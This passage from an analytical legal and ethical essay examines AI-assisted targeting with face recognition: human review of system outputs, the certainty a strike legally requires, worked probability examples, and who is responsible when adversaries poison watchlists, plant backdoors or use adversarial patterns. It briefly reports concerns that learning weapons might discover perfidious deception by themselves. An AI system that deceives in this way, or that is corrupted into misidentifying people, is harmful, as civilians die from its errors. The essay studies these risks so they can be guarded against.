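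The press reports need the same caution, because much of this account comes from Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials. Other newspapers reprinted or summarised Bloomberg's reporting, so their agreement adds little. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) summarises an earlier New York Times story, in which people briefed on the preliminary inquiry said the coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Times story gives the explanation some support, though the Times and Bloomberg may have spoken to the same officials. ARY News also says the Pentagon accepted responsibility, but a later report says the United States had not publicly done so.

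The Pentagon's findings would help settle these questions, but it hasn't released them. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to wait until after the US midterm elections at the earliest. In a report published in September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this went beyond negligence. The report isn't binding, as the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes.

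Palantir has since added a function to Maven that checks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. The function could have helped in Minab if it had access to the satellite images or the analyst's remarks, but not if it had only the old classification.

### What a real check needs

Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, Lewis and Sweeney (2025) make the related legal argument that the people who carry out a state's obligations in war must apply their own minds, conscientiously and intentionally, to the judgements the law demands. They don't say in general how far these people may rely on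 AI, but someone who only clicks "approve" isn't doing what they describe.

A reviewer needs time to catch an error. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets could do little more than listen for a man's voice. An army can do much of the checking before it finds the target, including who accused him, whether the photograph shows the right man and whether anyone has seen him do what he is accused of. The crew can then use the last few minutes to confirm that the man on the screen is still him. They need more time if new people have entered the building or the camera has lost him.

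The reviewer also needs evidence that could prove the identification wrong. He should see the original pictures and reports, including any that contradict the file, instead of a summary or a score. Someone should look for an innocent explanation, such as a second man with the same name or a phone that has changed hands. Extra time is unlikely to help much if the reviewer has only the record that produced the match.

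An army can test whether the check works by mixing known false targets into the cases under review, without letting any of them lead to an attack. Suppose a reviewer approves 99 of 100 genuine targets and 95 of 100 false ones. His approval multiplies the odds that a target is genuine by only about 1.04. The equivalent figure for the passport officers at their desks was about 6.7.

Finally, the reviewer has to be able to refuse. Refusing is hard if he has a daily quota to meet, or if he must prove that the man is a civilian before anyone will listen. His doubt should stop the attack until someone finds new evidence. Otherwise, his commander could send the same file to a colleague who will approve it, and the mistaken strike would go ahead.

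## How certain of an identity the law requires an attacker to be

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and requires attackers to check their targets and to treat people as civilians in case of doubt. It doesn't set a percentage of certainty that an attacker must reach, and states and lawyers disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. The question is harder when the attacker relies on records that someone may have altered.

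### The rules on doubt and verification

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48, on the principle of distinction, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to consider him one. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Those who plan an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target isn't a civilian, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is one.

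More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, France, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran and India have not, but they must still obey customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) considers it likely that the duty to verify is part of customary law, in civil wars as well as wars between states.

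The presumption in Article 50(1) is more contested. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Britain also said that the presumption doesn't override his duty to protect his own troops.

Article 50(1) concerns whether a person is a civilian, not who he is. But if the man on the drone's screen isn't the militia commander, he is probably a civilian, because most people in a village street are. So doubt about his identity is also doubt about whether the army may attack him.

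Legal writers usually illustrate the duty to verify with questions of status, such as whether a bridge is a military objective. Wolf concludes that the duty also covers identification, because otherwise an army could decide carefully whom it may attack and then lawfully be careless about finding that person. One of his examples is NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had its location wrong, and their databases still listed the embassy at its former address.

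By the same reasoning, Wolf extends the duty to every stage where an error could lead to an attack on a civilian. These stages include choosing the software, the features it looks for and the threshold, which often happens long before anyone plans a particular strike.

"Feasible" means practicable, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. On Wolf's reading, an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. The army should therefore start by measuring how often its system is wrong. If two in ten of the people it flags are civilians, halving that error rate would spare 100 civilians from being flagged for every 1,000 people on the list. If one in 100 is a civilian, halving the rate would spare five. The law might require a burdensome improvement in the first case but not in the second.

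There is no agreed standard for how long an army should delay an attack to avoid killing a civilian, so it can usually argue that a check it didn't make wasn't feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained in 2024 that some states treat the duty to take precautions more as a policy option than as a legal obligation.

### How the American position on doubt changed

*2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts by military lawyers and scholars on Articles of War, reports that the first edition of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual (2015) quoted the Protocol's rules on doubt but denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The department feared that a presumption would increase the danger to civilians, partly because fighters could exploit it by posing as civilians.

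In July 2023, the US Department of Defense reversed this position. Under the new text, quoted in Articles of War, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates otherwise. The department also added a section on verifying targets, but said commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments.

A former legal adviser objected in *Articles of War* that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that the manual doesn't specify how much certainty overcomes the presumption. The criticism is fair because information can "indicate" something weakly or strongly. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, calls the change in legal interpretation significant but says it creates confusion about implementation.

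The Pentagon does not seem to have revised the manual since, but it now has fewer people to apply it. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that he also made deep cuts to the programme for reducing civilian harm. US Central Command had warned him in a memo that cutting its team would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The programme may now return in part. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's civilian protection centre, which had scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work.

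These cuts affect what is feasible. An officer with no one to check a target may truthfully say that a check was impossible. But if the state could rely on that excuse, it could reduce its legal duties by dismissing staff. In 2000, a committee of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets.

### Four standards of certainty

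In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal held that nobody may attack a person when it isn't reasonable, on the information available to the attacker, to believe that the person is a combatant.

Israel's Supreme Court set a demanding standard in 2006 for attacks on civilians suspected of taking part in hostilities. The army needs thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities, and an independent investigation must examine after the attack whether the army identified the person correctly.

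American rules of engagement in Iraq in 2003 required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. In 2013, President Obama adopted a stricter policy for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, requiring "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. His administration didn't claim that the law of war required this stricter standard.

The remaining possibility is for the law to require a minimum probability that the identification is correct. Vestner (2025), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization*, expects AI to make some of the vaguer parts of targeting law more objective, and such a threshold would be an obvious way to do this.

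Suppose a drone scans a crowd of 1,000 people that includes the commander, and the screen shows a 95 percent match for one man. If the system wrongly flags 5 percent of strangers, it will flag about 50 of them, so the probability that this man is the commander is only about 2 percent. The 95 percent figure may be a similarity score or an accuracy rate, but neither measures that probability. Attacking him on the match alone would fail any sensible standard.

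The most favourable reading is that, after allowing for the size of the crowd, the man really has a 95 percent chance of being the person in the record. Now suppose the army learns that an intruder had access to its gallery. If *t* is the chance that the commander's entry is false, then

P(he is the commander) = 0.95 × (1 − *t*)

assuming that a false entry never leads to the real commander. The result is about 86 percent if *t* is 10 percent, and about 48 percent if *t* is 50 percent. The army will rarely know *t*. An intruder who changed ten of 10,000 entries changed only 0.1 percent of them, but he probably chose them carefully, and the commander's would be an obvious choice.

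| Standard | The 95 percent match | The same match after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | Possibly enough, depending on the other evidence and the urgency | Not enough until someone has checked the entry or found independent evidence |
| Reasonable certainty | Arguably met | Probably not met |
| Near certainty | Not met, with a one in 20 chance of error | Not met |
| A match score of at least 95 percent | Met | Still met |

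A threshold on the match score gives the same result after the breach because the software compares the man's face with whatever photograph is in the file. A threshold on the probability that he is the commander would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to estimate *t*.

An advantage of a numerical standard is that it shows how many mistakes to expect. An army that attacks 200 people, each with a 95 percent chance of being the right person, should expect to attack ten wrong ones. A commander would have to approve that figure explicitly, which a standard of "reasonable" certainty doesn't require. "Near certainty" also depends on the attackers' judgement of their own evidence, although it sounds safer. General Petraeus said of the Takhar strike that "we knew", but the evidence strongly suggests that they had followed the wrong man.

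A reasonable-belief standard is best suited to manipulated data because it covers everything the attacker knew or could have found out about the record. Its weaknesses are that two competent officers can disagree about what is reasonable, and that a court may not review the decision for years, if ever.

### When a mistake is lawful

An attacker must check a target's identity properly, but he doesn't break the law just because he turns out to be wrong. Courts judge his decision by the information he had or could reasonably have obtained at the time. An American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this idea to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway because he mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him. The judges acquitted him of that charge because of how the situation had appeared to him when he acted.

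A rule that made every mistake unlawful would also treat careful and reckless attackers alike. An army could verify a man's identity with two independent sources, find no sign of tampering and still kill a civilian because of an excellent forgery. The army would have a good case that it had complied with Article 57.

An honest belief isn't enough if the attacker could easily have discovered the error. Nobody has suggested that the Americans knew they were bombing a school in Minab, yet the UN fact-finding mission concluded that they had failed in their duty to verify. The Takhar strike also looks hard to defend. The special forces had months to check whether a real man called Zabet Amanullah existed, and checking would have put no soldier in danger. The ICRC says more generally that apologies for careless targeting mistakes fall well short of what the law requires.

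The legal scholars who made the 97.53 percent argument suggest that using an insufficiently reliable face recognition system could breach a duty of care. They argue that attacking a civilian because of a false match would be indiscriminate, and therefore an arbitrary killing under human rights law. The claim about the duty of care is convincing if the army knew, or should have known, that the system was unreliable in the conditions where it was used. But a single false match doesn't show that a system was unreliable, since even a very good system will sometimes produce one.

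It is also odd to call a missile aimed at one misidentified man indiscriminate, because the term normally describes attacks that aren't, or can't be, aimed at a specific military objective. Wolf argues, more plausibly, that a method of selecting targets may be indiscriminate if it produces an extremely high rate of false positives and human reviewers don't correct them. Attacking everyone on a list like SKYNET's, on which perhaps one person in 100 was a courier, would surely qualify, though there is no evidence that anyone did this.

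Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, reasons that if Israel had attacked everyone Lavender listed, the reported 10 percent error rate would mean 3,700 people unlawfully targeted. But that figure counts classification errors. Some of these attacks could have been lawful mistakes, and some attacks on real militants could have been unlawful because of the expected harm to their families. Even so, the army has a weak claim to have done everything feasible to verify its targets if its reviewers spent 20 seconds on each name.

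### When the wrong person is also a lawful target

If the man isn't the commander but another fighter in the same militia, the attack doesn't violate the principle of distinction. The chance that the person attacked is a lawful target is therefore

P(lawful) = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

where *p* is the chance that he is the commander, *c* the chance that the commander is a lawful target, and *s* the chance that someone mistaken for him is one. Suppose that the commander certainly is a lawful target, so that *c* is 1, and that *p* is only 50 percent. In a training camp where nine in ten people are fighters, the man is still a lawful target with a probability of 95 percent. In a village where one in 50 is a fighter, the figure is 51 percent.

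Identity therefore matters most where civilians are present, which is also where armies have the most reason to use face recognition. The formula can mislead if the adversary chooses the victim. An adversary who wants the army to kill a civilian will swap in a civilian's photograph, which makes *s* zero even in the camp.

An attacker who fires without checking and happens to kill a fighter may still be at fault, because he neglected his duty to verify the target even though it was lawful. A civilian who occasionally takes part in fighting loses his protection only while he is doing so. If an attacker mistakes such a civilian for a commander and strikes him while he is asleep at home, the attacker can't justify the strike by pointing to the civilian's part in fighting the week before.

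### Whether face recognition helps to protect civilians

The scholars who make the 97.53 percent argument say that face recognition can help armies distinguish between fighters and civilians. Soldiers could compare faces in a crowd with records of known combatants and non-combatants, and spare people they might otherwise have shot. The scholars see no rule that forbids this, and say that its legality depends on how an army uses the software. They accept that it doesn't help with someone who fights only sporadically, because only his conduct counts. They also warn against attacking people for what they did in the past. A face match with an old file could lead to such an attack if the person laid down his arms years ago.

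Andersin is more worried about civilians, but she doesn't reject the technology. She agrees that it can improve identification, and discusses an argument that armies which have it must use it because they must do everything feasible to verify targets. She objects that it establishes only identity, not legal status, and that bad angles and shadows make false matches likely in crowded places such as Gaza. She gives the example of 200,000 people and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, although this would produce 200 false identifications, not the 2,000 she states.

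Andersin's conclusion that the reported use of face recognition in Gaza endangers civilians is plausible, and she quotes an Israeli official who said the technology had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. But the public evidence concerns people whom soldiers detained or questioned. No source shows that Lavender used face matches or that a face match led to an air strike, and Andersin stresses that the reports are hard to verify. Her criticism of rushed reviews has better support than her criticism of face recognition in Gaza.

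The two sides differ more over the data. The other scholars think the main legal risk lies in collecting and processing it, which the law of war regulates only through weapons reviews. Andersin argues that the duty of constant care may require states to keep biometric data accurate before and throughout military operations, though she admits the duty's scope is unsettled.

This difference determines whether neglecting a gallery can itself break the law. Andersin's reading seems better, at least for a gallery that an army uses to choose targets. If a false entry can cause a missile strike on the wrong person, checking the entries is part of verifying the target. Wolf's argument that the duty applies at every stage supports this conclusion.

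### What a known risk of manipulation changes

Any biometric system could be manipulated, so an army that treated this possibility alone as doubt under Article 50(1) could never rely on one. The enemy could also stop attacks just by claiming to have broken into the gallery. The general risk of manipulation does make it reasonable to expect the army to prepare, for example by keeping protected copies of the records and a log of changes, and by testing the model for backdoors.

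Evidence of a breach changes which checks are feasible. Without such evidence, retrieving the original file for every match might delay each attack by a day and almost never reveal an error. After a breach, the same delay might save someone's life, so Wolf's weighing of costs and benefits could make the check compulsory. The army could compare the entry with a copy from before the intrusion, or confirm the man's identity through a source that has never used the gallery. Until it has checked, it could still use the match to decide whom to watch. If the man starts preparing to fire a rocket, his conduct may make him a lawful target whoever he is.

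News of the breach also has to reach the people who plan attacks. A security team may want to keep an intrusion secret while it investigates, but the planners would go on trusting records that their own army has reason to doubt. Any mistake the planners make as a result may be honest, but the army as a whole would find it hard to argue that warning them wasn't feasible.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party but conducts legal reviews under its own directives. Lawyers debate whether the article covers software that only advises people. It should at least cover software that helps decide whom to attack, because such software can make a lawful missile part of an unlawful method of warfare.

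Reviewers normally consider a weapon's expected use and don't have to anticipate every possible abuse. But an army at war should expect its enemy to interfere with a system used to target enemy commanders. Testing a face recognition system only with unaltered photographs and an intact gallery would therefore leave out part of its expected use. Reviewers should also ask what the operator sees when a record has changed, and whether the operator can still identify the target without the system.

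The approval should apply only to the version and use that the reviewers examined. A supplier may replace the model, or an army may start using a checkpoint watchlist for air strikes. Soldiers at a checkpoint can question someone whose record is wrong, so reviewers might reasonably have accepted an error rate that would be far too high for an air strike.

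## Who is responsible when a deceived system kills the wrong person

The army that fires has the duty to verify its target. But suppose an enemy intelligence service breaks into that army's watchlist and puts a schoolteacher's photograph in a militia commander's entry, and a drone kills the teacher. The army fired the missile at a victim the enemy chose. The law of war places its strictest duties on whoever carries out an attack. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, warns that if it isn't clear who that is, each side can call the other the attacker and deny responsibility.

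### Ruses, perfidy, shielding and attacks

A ruse misleads the enemy without breaking any rule of the law of war, so it is lawful. Camouflage, false radio messages and dummy equipment are all ruses. Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, cites the dummy parachutists that the Allies dropped over Normandy on D-Day to draw German troops away from the beaches. The dummies fell in several places where civilians lived.

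A fighter commits perfidy if he leads his enemy to believe that the law protects him, intending to betray that belief, for example by pretending to surrender and then opening fire. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. Some lawyers call such a deception "simple perfidy" if it brings a military advantage but no death, injury or capture. A separate rule prohibits misuse of the red cross emblem.

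Human shielding means using civilians or other protected people to deter an attack on fighters or military objects. The Protocol prohibits this too.

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". An attacker must aim only at lawful targets, take precautions, and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (the rule of proportionality). A party whose operation isn't an attack must still distinguish civilians from fighters and take constant care to spare civilians, but it doesn't have to weigh expected civilian harm against its military advantage.

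### Deceiving a machine

A false photograph isn't violent, and the person who plants it never touches the weapon. Lawyers faced the same difficulty with cyber operations and mostly resolved it by looking at their effects. The International Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 27*, a set of worked examples about redirected missiles, reports wide agreement that an operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to kill, injure or cause damage, even if its means are harmless in themselves.

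Control is a harder problem. A hacker who takes over a drone and flies it into a house is plainly the attacker, but an adversary who corrupts a watchlist controls only one input to a decision that the deployer still makes, perhaps weeks later and after several other checks.

Perfidy raises a different problem because the deceived party may be software. Kwik prefers to read the rule as covering only the deception of people, because a machine executes its program and can't be fooled. He thinks it's easier to speak of perfidy when a human operator sees a false label and cancels the strike.

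Under this reading, the same trick would become harder to condemn as the deployer removed people from the decision. But the rule exists so that fighters can trust signs of protection. If drones keep sparing disguised fighters, the deployer will stop trusting those signs, and real medics will be in more danger whether a person or a program reads the signs. A rule based on what the adversary was pretending to be would protect medics better.

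An adversary could also fake human shields by making a surveillance system detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound, so that the deployer abandons the strike as disproportionate. Kwik's first instinct is that this isn't human shielding, because no real civilian is in danger, though he accepts that there are reasonable arguments on both sides. He compares it to spreading a false rumour that civilians live beside an arms depot.

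### Five aims

Kwik sorts these deceptions by what the adversary wants the system to do. His examples mostly involve soldiers' uniforms, tanks and sentry guns, but the table applies his categories to identity data.

| What the adversary wants | Example | Is the adversary an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors against the deployer's forces | It files one of the army's own officers under the commander's name | Yes |
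| Errors against civilians | It files a schoolteacher under the commander's name | Yes |
| Errors against anyone | It plants false sightings everywhere so that the army wastes its missiles | Yes, if it can foresee death, injury or damage |
| Missed targets | Its fighters wear patterns that prevent a match | Usually not |
| A general loss of accuracy | It corrupts templates at random so that the army stops trusting the system | Depends on the harm it can foresee |

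The last aim makes sense because random errors are easier to cause than specific ones, and an army that no longer trusts its software may stop using it.

In the first two categories, the adversary wants violence, so Kwik treats the deception as an attack without further inquiry. In the others, he asks whether the adversary can foresee death, injury, or damage to objects. It doesn't matter that the adversary can't tell, or doesn't care, whether soldiers or civilians will be hit.

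Lawyers haven't settled how likely the harm must be before it counts as foreseeable. Kwik gives the example of an adversary who poisons a system so that it fires more readily. The deployer won't use the system until next month and could use it anywhere. Kwik considers that harm too abstract to make the adversary an attacker, although the adversary may still breach the duty of constant care. Civilian deaths are much easier to foresee if the system protects convoys and the adversary knows that the poisoning will make it inaccurate in cities. Backdoors are the most likely to qualify as attacks, because the adversary decides when and where the error occurs.

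An adversary that counts as an attacker has an attacker's duties. If it wants an army's software to fire on that army's own officers, it must make sure that the people the software will select are lawful targets. It must also weigh the likely civilian deaths and, where it can, trigger the error when few civilians are nearby.

Whether causing a system to miss a target counts as an attack depends partly on what counts as damage, and states disagree about that. According to the International Cyber Law Toolkit, Denmark, Israel and Peru count only physical damage, while France, Germany, Japan and others hold that disabling a system can be enough. Under the broader view, disabling an army's entire recognition system might be an attack even if no one is hurt. This would make little difference to civilians, since the system is a military object and is less likely to fire when it can't recognize targets.

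### When the harm is foreseen but not intended

The Oslo Manual, which a group of experts published in 2020, isn't binding, but lawyers often use it as a starting point. Under Rule 45, a person who "wrests control of a weapon system" becomes responsible for its later use, according to how much control he has and for how long. The commentary also covers a hacker who interferes with a weapon without fully controlling it. According to Kwik's summary, the hacker takes over the attacker's responsibility if he knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon strike a target or type of target of his choice, or if he intends it to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately.

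If the hacker only foresees that the enemy's weapon will strike indiscriminately, the commentary says he may breach the general duties to take constant care and to protect civilians under his control. Kwik infers that the deployer remains the attacker in this case, because the manual would otherwise have cited the articles on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks.

William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, uses the term "parry" for diverting an enemy's violence from its intended target without aiming it at anything else. In Boothby's view, people who parry don't become the attacker, because they aren't using the weapon as their own.

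In a hypothetical case, a gun tower uses face recognition to look for wanted fighters in a market. Some fighters corrupt its gallery to get past it, knowing that it will probably shoot shoppers at random. They don't need it to hit anyone. Under the Oslo Manual, as Kwik reads it, the fighters may have broken their general duties, but the army that owns the tower is still the attacker. Boothby's test gives the same result, because the fighters chose no new target. Kwik, however, would treat the fighters as attackers, so they would have to consider whether the likely deaths were excessive and whether they could get past in some other way.

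Kwik goes further because even a careful deployer often can't detect such a deception until it takes effect. If only the deployer has an attacker's duties, nobody who knows about the danger is obliged to weigh it. He and Boothby disagree less when the consequences are very uncertain, since Kwik agrees that the adversary doesn't become the attacker if it can't tell where violence will result, or whether there will be any.

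Lawyers took up the dispute again in 2026, mostly because of drones. Maxime Nijs, a researcher at Ghent University, supports Kwik in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026). In his example, one state fires GPS-guided drones at another's military headquarters, the defender jams their navigation, and one of them hits a block of flats. Nijs considers the jamming an attack because the defender could foresee that drones would crash, but he considers it an attack on the drones, which are lawful targets. The deaths in the flats are incidental harm, so the defender must weigh them against the value of stopping the drones and use a safer defence if one is available.

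Boothby replied, in effect, two months later in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), though he calls his thoughts preliminary. He finds it hard to call a mere deflection an attack, because the violence still comes from the state that fired. Corn also doubts that corrupting an enemy's decision amounts to controlling the enemy's weapon, and he worries that treating it as control would arguably release the deceived side from its own duty to take precautions.

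These questions also arise in practice. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* describes three drones that crossed from Russia into Latvia on 7 May. One exploded at an oil storage facility and damaged empty tanks. Latvia protested to Russia.

Kwik and Nijs have the better argument about foreseeability. Once lawyers accept that harmless means can be an attack if they have foreseeable violent effects, it's hard to see why a party that expects those effects should be exempt because it doesn't want them. But the definition also requires violence "against the adversary", which is harder to establish for false identities than for jammed drones. The International Cyber Law Toolkit concludes that a state which hacks an incoming missile and steers it into a neighbourhood the state itself controls hasn't carried out an attack, even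 if it did so to accuse the enemy of a war crime.

Nijs avoids this problem because jamming destroys the enemy's drones. When a false record leads an army to the wrong man, the army's missile works as intended, and the only people harmed may be civilians from the deceiver's own side. Kwik's category of errors against civilians doesn't address this limit. On the Toolkit's reasoning, much could depend on who controls the place where the victim lives. A force that gets its own civilians killed this way would still fail in its duty to protect them, but that is a much less serious charge than attacking them.

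### Four cases

Kwik discusses soldiers whom software fails to detect and soldiers whom it labels as Red Cross staff, which are close to the first and last cases below. Neither he nor the others discuss the phone or false-record cases, so the results for those two are inferences from their tests. The Oslo Manual's rule concerns hackers who interfere with weapons, so it fits all four cases only by analogy.

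| Case | Kwik's test | Oslo Manual | Boothby's parry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fighter hides his face from recognition | Normally not an attack | The deployer remains the attacker | Nothing to parry, as he redirects no violence |
| A fighter gives his phone to a stranger | An attack if he can foresee a strike on whoever has the phone | The deployer remains the attacker, unless the fighter has chosen the stranger as a target | A parry, with the same exception |
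| A force files a civilian's face under a commander's name | An attack on a civilian | The force is responsible | Not a parry, because the force chose the victim |
| A fighter makes the system label him a medic | Normally not an attack, but possibly perfidy | The deployer remains the attacker | Nothing to parry |

Hiding from a camera is an ordinary ruse, like camouflage. A disguise can occasionally make the software match a fighter to somebody else, but he usually can't know that it will, or who that person will be. It would be different if he had tested the disguise and knew that it made the software match him to his neighbour. Even if his disguise is undetectable, he may not pose as a civilian to get close enough to kill, because the Protocol lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy.

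The hardest case is a fighter who gives his phone to a stranger. He can't easily foresee that the stranger will die if the army uses phones only to find and arrest people, but he can if everyone in the area knows that it uses them to aim missiles. In that case, Kwik's test would make him an attacker, and it's difficult to see how the attack could be lawful, since the only person it is likely to hit is a civilian. Under the other two tests, it matters whether he chose the stranger to die in his place or only wanted the missile to go elsewhere. Leaving the phone on a bus is closer to a parry than giving it to a particular man, even though it may put forty people at risk.

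Handing the phone to a stranger resembles human shielding because it endangers a civilian to protect a fighter. But a human shield normally works because the enemy sees the civilian and holds back, whereas here the army attacks because it doesn't realise the stranger is a civilian. Whether or not this counts as shielding, the fighter fails in his duty to spare civilians if he expects the stranger to die.

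The three tests agree most clearly about the false record. In Kwik's closest example, a fictional one from Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), an adversary hands out toy turtles at a market in an occupied town. A pattern on the shells makes the occupier's sentry guns mistake the toys for rifles, and the guns kill dozens of villagers. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was itself an attack on civilians, carried out through the occupier's guns. A force that falsely records a schoolteacher as a militia commander has likewise chosen a civilian and relied on the enemy to kill him.

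Some doubt remains because the strike may come months after the force changes the entry, and a reviewer may catch the error, which makes the death harder to foresee. But a watchlist entry that marks one man for attack is much more specific than a poisoned model that might misfire anywhere. It also wouldn't help the force to say it only wanted the army to believe the real commander was dead, since the plan works only if the army kills the other man.

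This framework does not cover private informants, because Kwik assumes an adversary seeking a military advantage. Someone who denounces a rival over a feud falls under ordinary criminal law, as in the Herat case.

A fighter whose sunglasses cause the software to label him a medic makes the system less violent, so he probably isn't an attacker. Whether he commits perfidy depends on what he does next and what he knows. If an operator sees the label and holds fire, and the fighter then uses the opportunity to kill soldiers, the case for perfidy is strong. If he just walks away, it is simple perfidy at most. He can't see the system's output, so he may know only that the drone didn't fire, not why. In that case it's hard to say he meant to abuse a medic's protection. If he wears a red cross, he is misusing the emblem however the software labels him.

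### What the deployer still owes

Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, an enemy's violations don't release an army from its duties to civilians. Kwik compares a deceived army with one that faces human shields. The enemy breaks the law by using the shields, but the army still can't carry out a disproportionate attack and blame the enemy for the excess deaths. Similarly, an army whose enemy corrupts its watchlist must still monitor the system, step in when it behaves unexpectedly, and protect civilians from its errors.

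These duties cover only deceptions that the deployer could foresee and identify. An army that trained its model on unchecked data from the internet would find it hard to defend its conduct.

Nijs's own argument partly supports Corn's worry. Nijs reasons that if the jamming is a separate attack, the state that fired the drones doesn't have to include in its proportionality assessment the civilians whom the jamming endangers, just as it wouldn't have to include people hit by debris if the defender shot the drones down. But he holds that the state must make its drones as robust as it feasibly can against known interference, for instance by adding a second navigation system, and suggests that failing to do so might make its attacks indiscriminate.

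This relief shouldn't extend to identity data. The state that fired the drones never aimed at the block of flats, but an army acting on a false record does aim at the schoolteacher, and it has to verify its targets. The enemy can therefore be responsible for attacking him and the army for failing to check who he was, and neither side's responsibility reduces the other's. If the army did check his identity properly, the enemy alone may be at fault.

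### Intent and evidence

All three tests depend to some extent on what the adversary knew or wanted, and Boothby concedes that intent will probably be difficult to establish. Kwik answers that courts routinely infer state of mind from evidence, which here would be the technical features of the deception. An adversary that uses a backdoor has such precise control that it almost certainly wanted the result.

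This works less well for records and phones. A wrong photograph in a file looks the same whether an enemy agent put it there or a clerk mixed up two prisoners, and investigators cannot tell from a phone in a dead man's pocket why he had it. Kwik's test at least has a practical advantage over the other two, because foreseeability is easier to prove than purpose. Investigators can show that a fighter knew missiles followed phones without showing that he wanted the stranger dead.

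The deployer also holds most of the evidence. The adversary can remove a pattern or throw away a disguise, while the gallery, the logs and the model stay with the army that fired. Kwik therefore wants deployers to keep proper records and examine their systems after attacks. But an army that has killed a civilian through carelessness has an obvious reason to blame enemy deception. An army that claims deception should have to show independent investigators the altered entry, the original and the log of changes, and its claim deserves little weight if it doesn't.

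Kwik accepts that evidence will often be missing or secret, and says his framework is mainly for parties acting in good faith who want to know their duties in advance. That is a fair defence, but it offers little to the schoolteacher's family.

### The manual on AI in warfare

More guidance may come from the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, which the law professors Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts are leading at the US military academy at West Point. The institute expects the work to continue into 2027. NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026), a report on an April 2026 drafting meeting in Singapore, gives 2028 as the date for the manual. Kwik is on the drafting team, but the manual won't necessarily adopt his view, since its editors want to record the range of reasonable legal opinions and explain existing law, not create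 new law.

Speakers in Singapore raised two problems that none of the three tests solves. Dora Velenczei warned that weapons which learn by trial and error might discover on their own that false surrender signals or medical symbols work, and so deceive without anyone intending it. She proposed testing systems for this before use and requiring human oversight whenever they deal with signs of protected status.

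Samuel White discussed adversaries who poison data in peacetime. According to NUS CIL, the rules on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force give only partial guidance on this. A false face or a backdoor could sit in an army's system for years before a war begins, and whoever planted it might not have known that a war would come or whom the army would kill.

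## Whether it can be right to kill on a probable identity

Even if lawyers agreed on who is responsible for a death caused by a false record, an army would still have to decide whether to fire when it knows a record might be false. The law doesn't settle this question, because a lawful attack can still be morally wrong.

Philosophers say that someone is liable to be killed if he has lost his right not to be killed, usually by helping to threaten others. They disagree about whether every combatant is liable. To keep the question simple, assume that the hunted militia commander is liable and that a stranger mistaken for him isn't.

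### The precision argument

People who favour using identification software in war often argue along these lines:

1. An army at war is going to attack somebody.
2. If it identifies people, even imperfectly, it will kill fewer uninvolved people than if it uses cruder methods, such as shelling a district or firing at any group of young men.
3. An army that is going to attack should use the method that kills fewer uninvolved people.

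The argument that imperfect identification is better than none is a good one when the army would have attacked anyway. If soldiers under fire from a crowded street are about to shoot back, a camera that picks out known fighters could save bystanders, even if it sometimes picks the wrong man.

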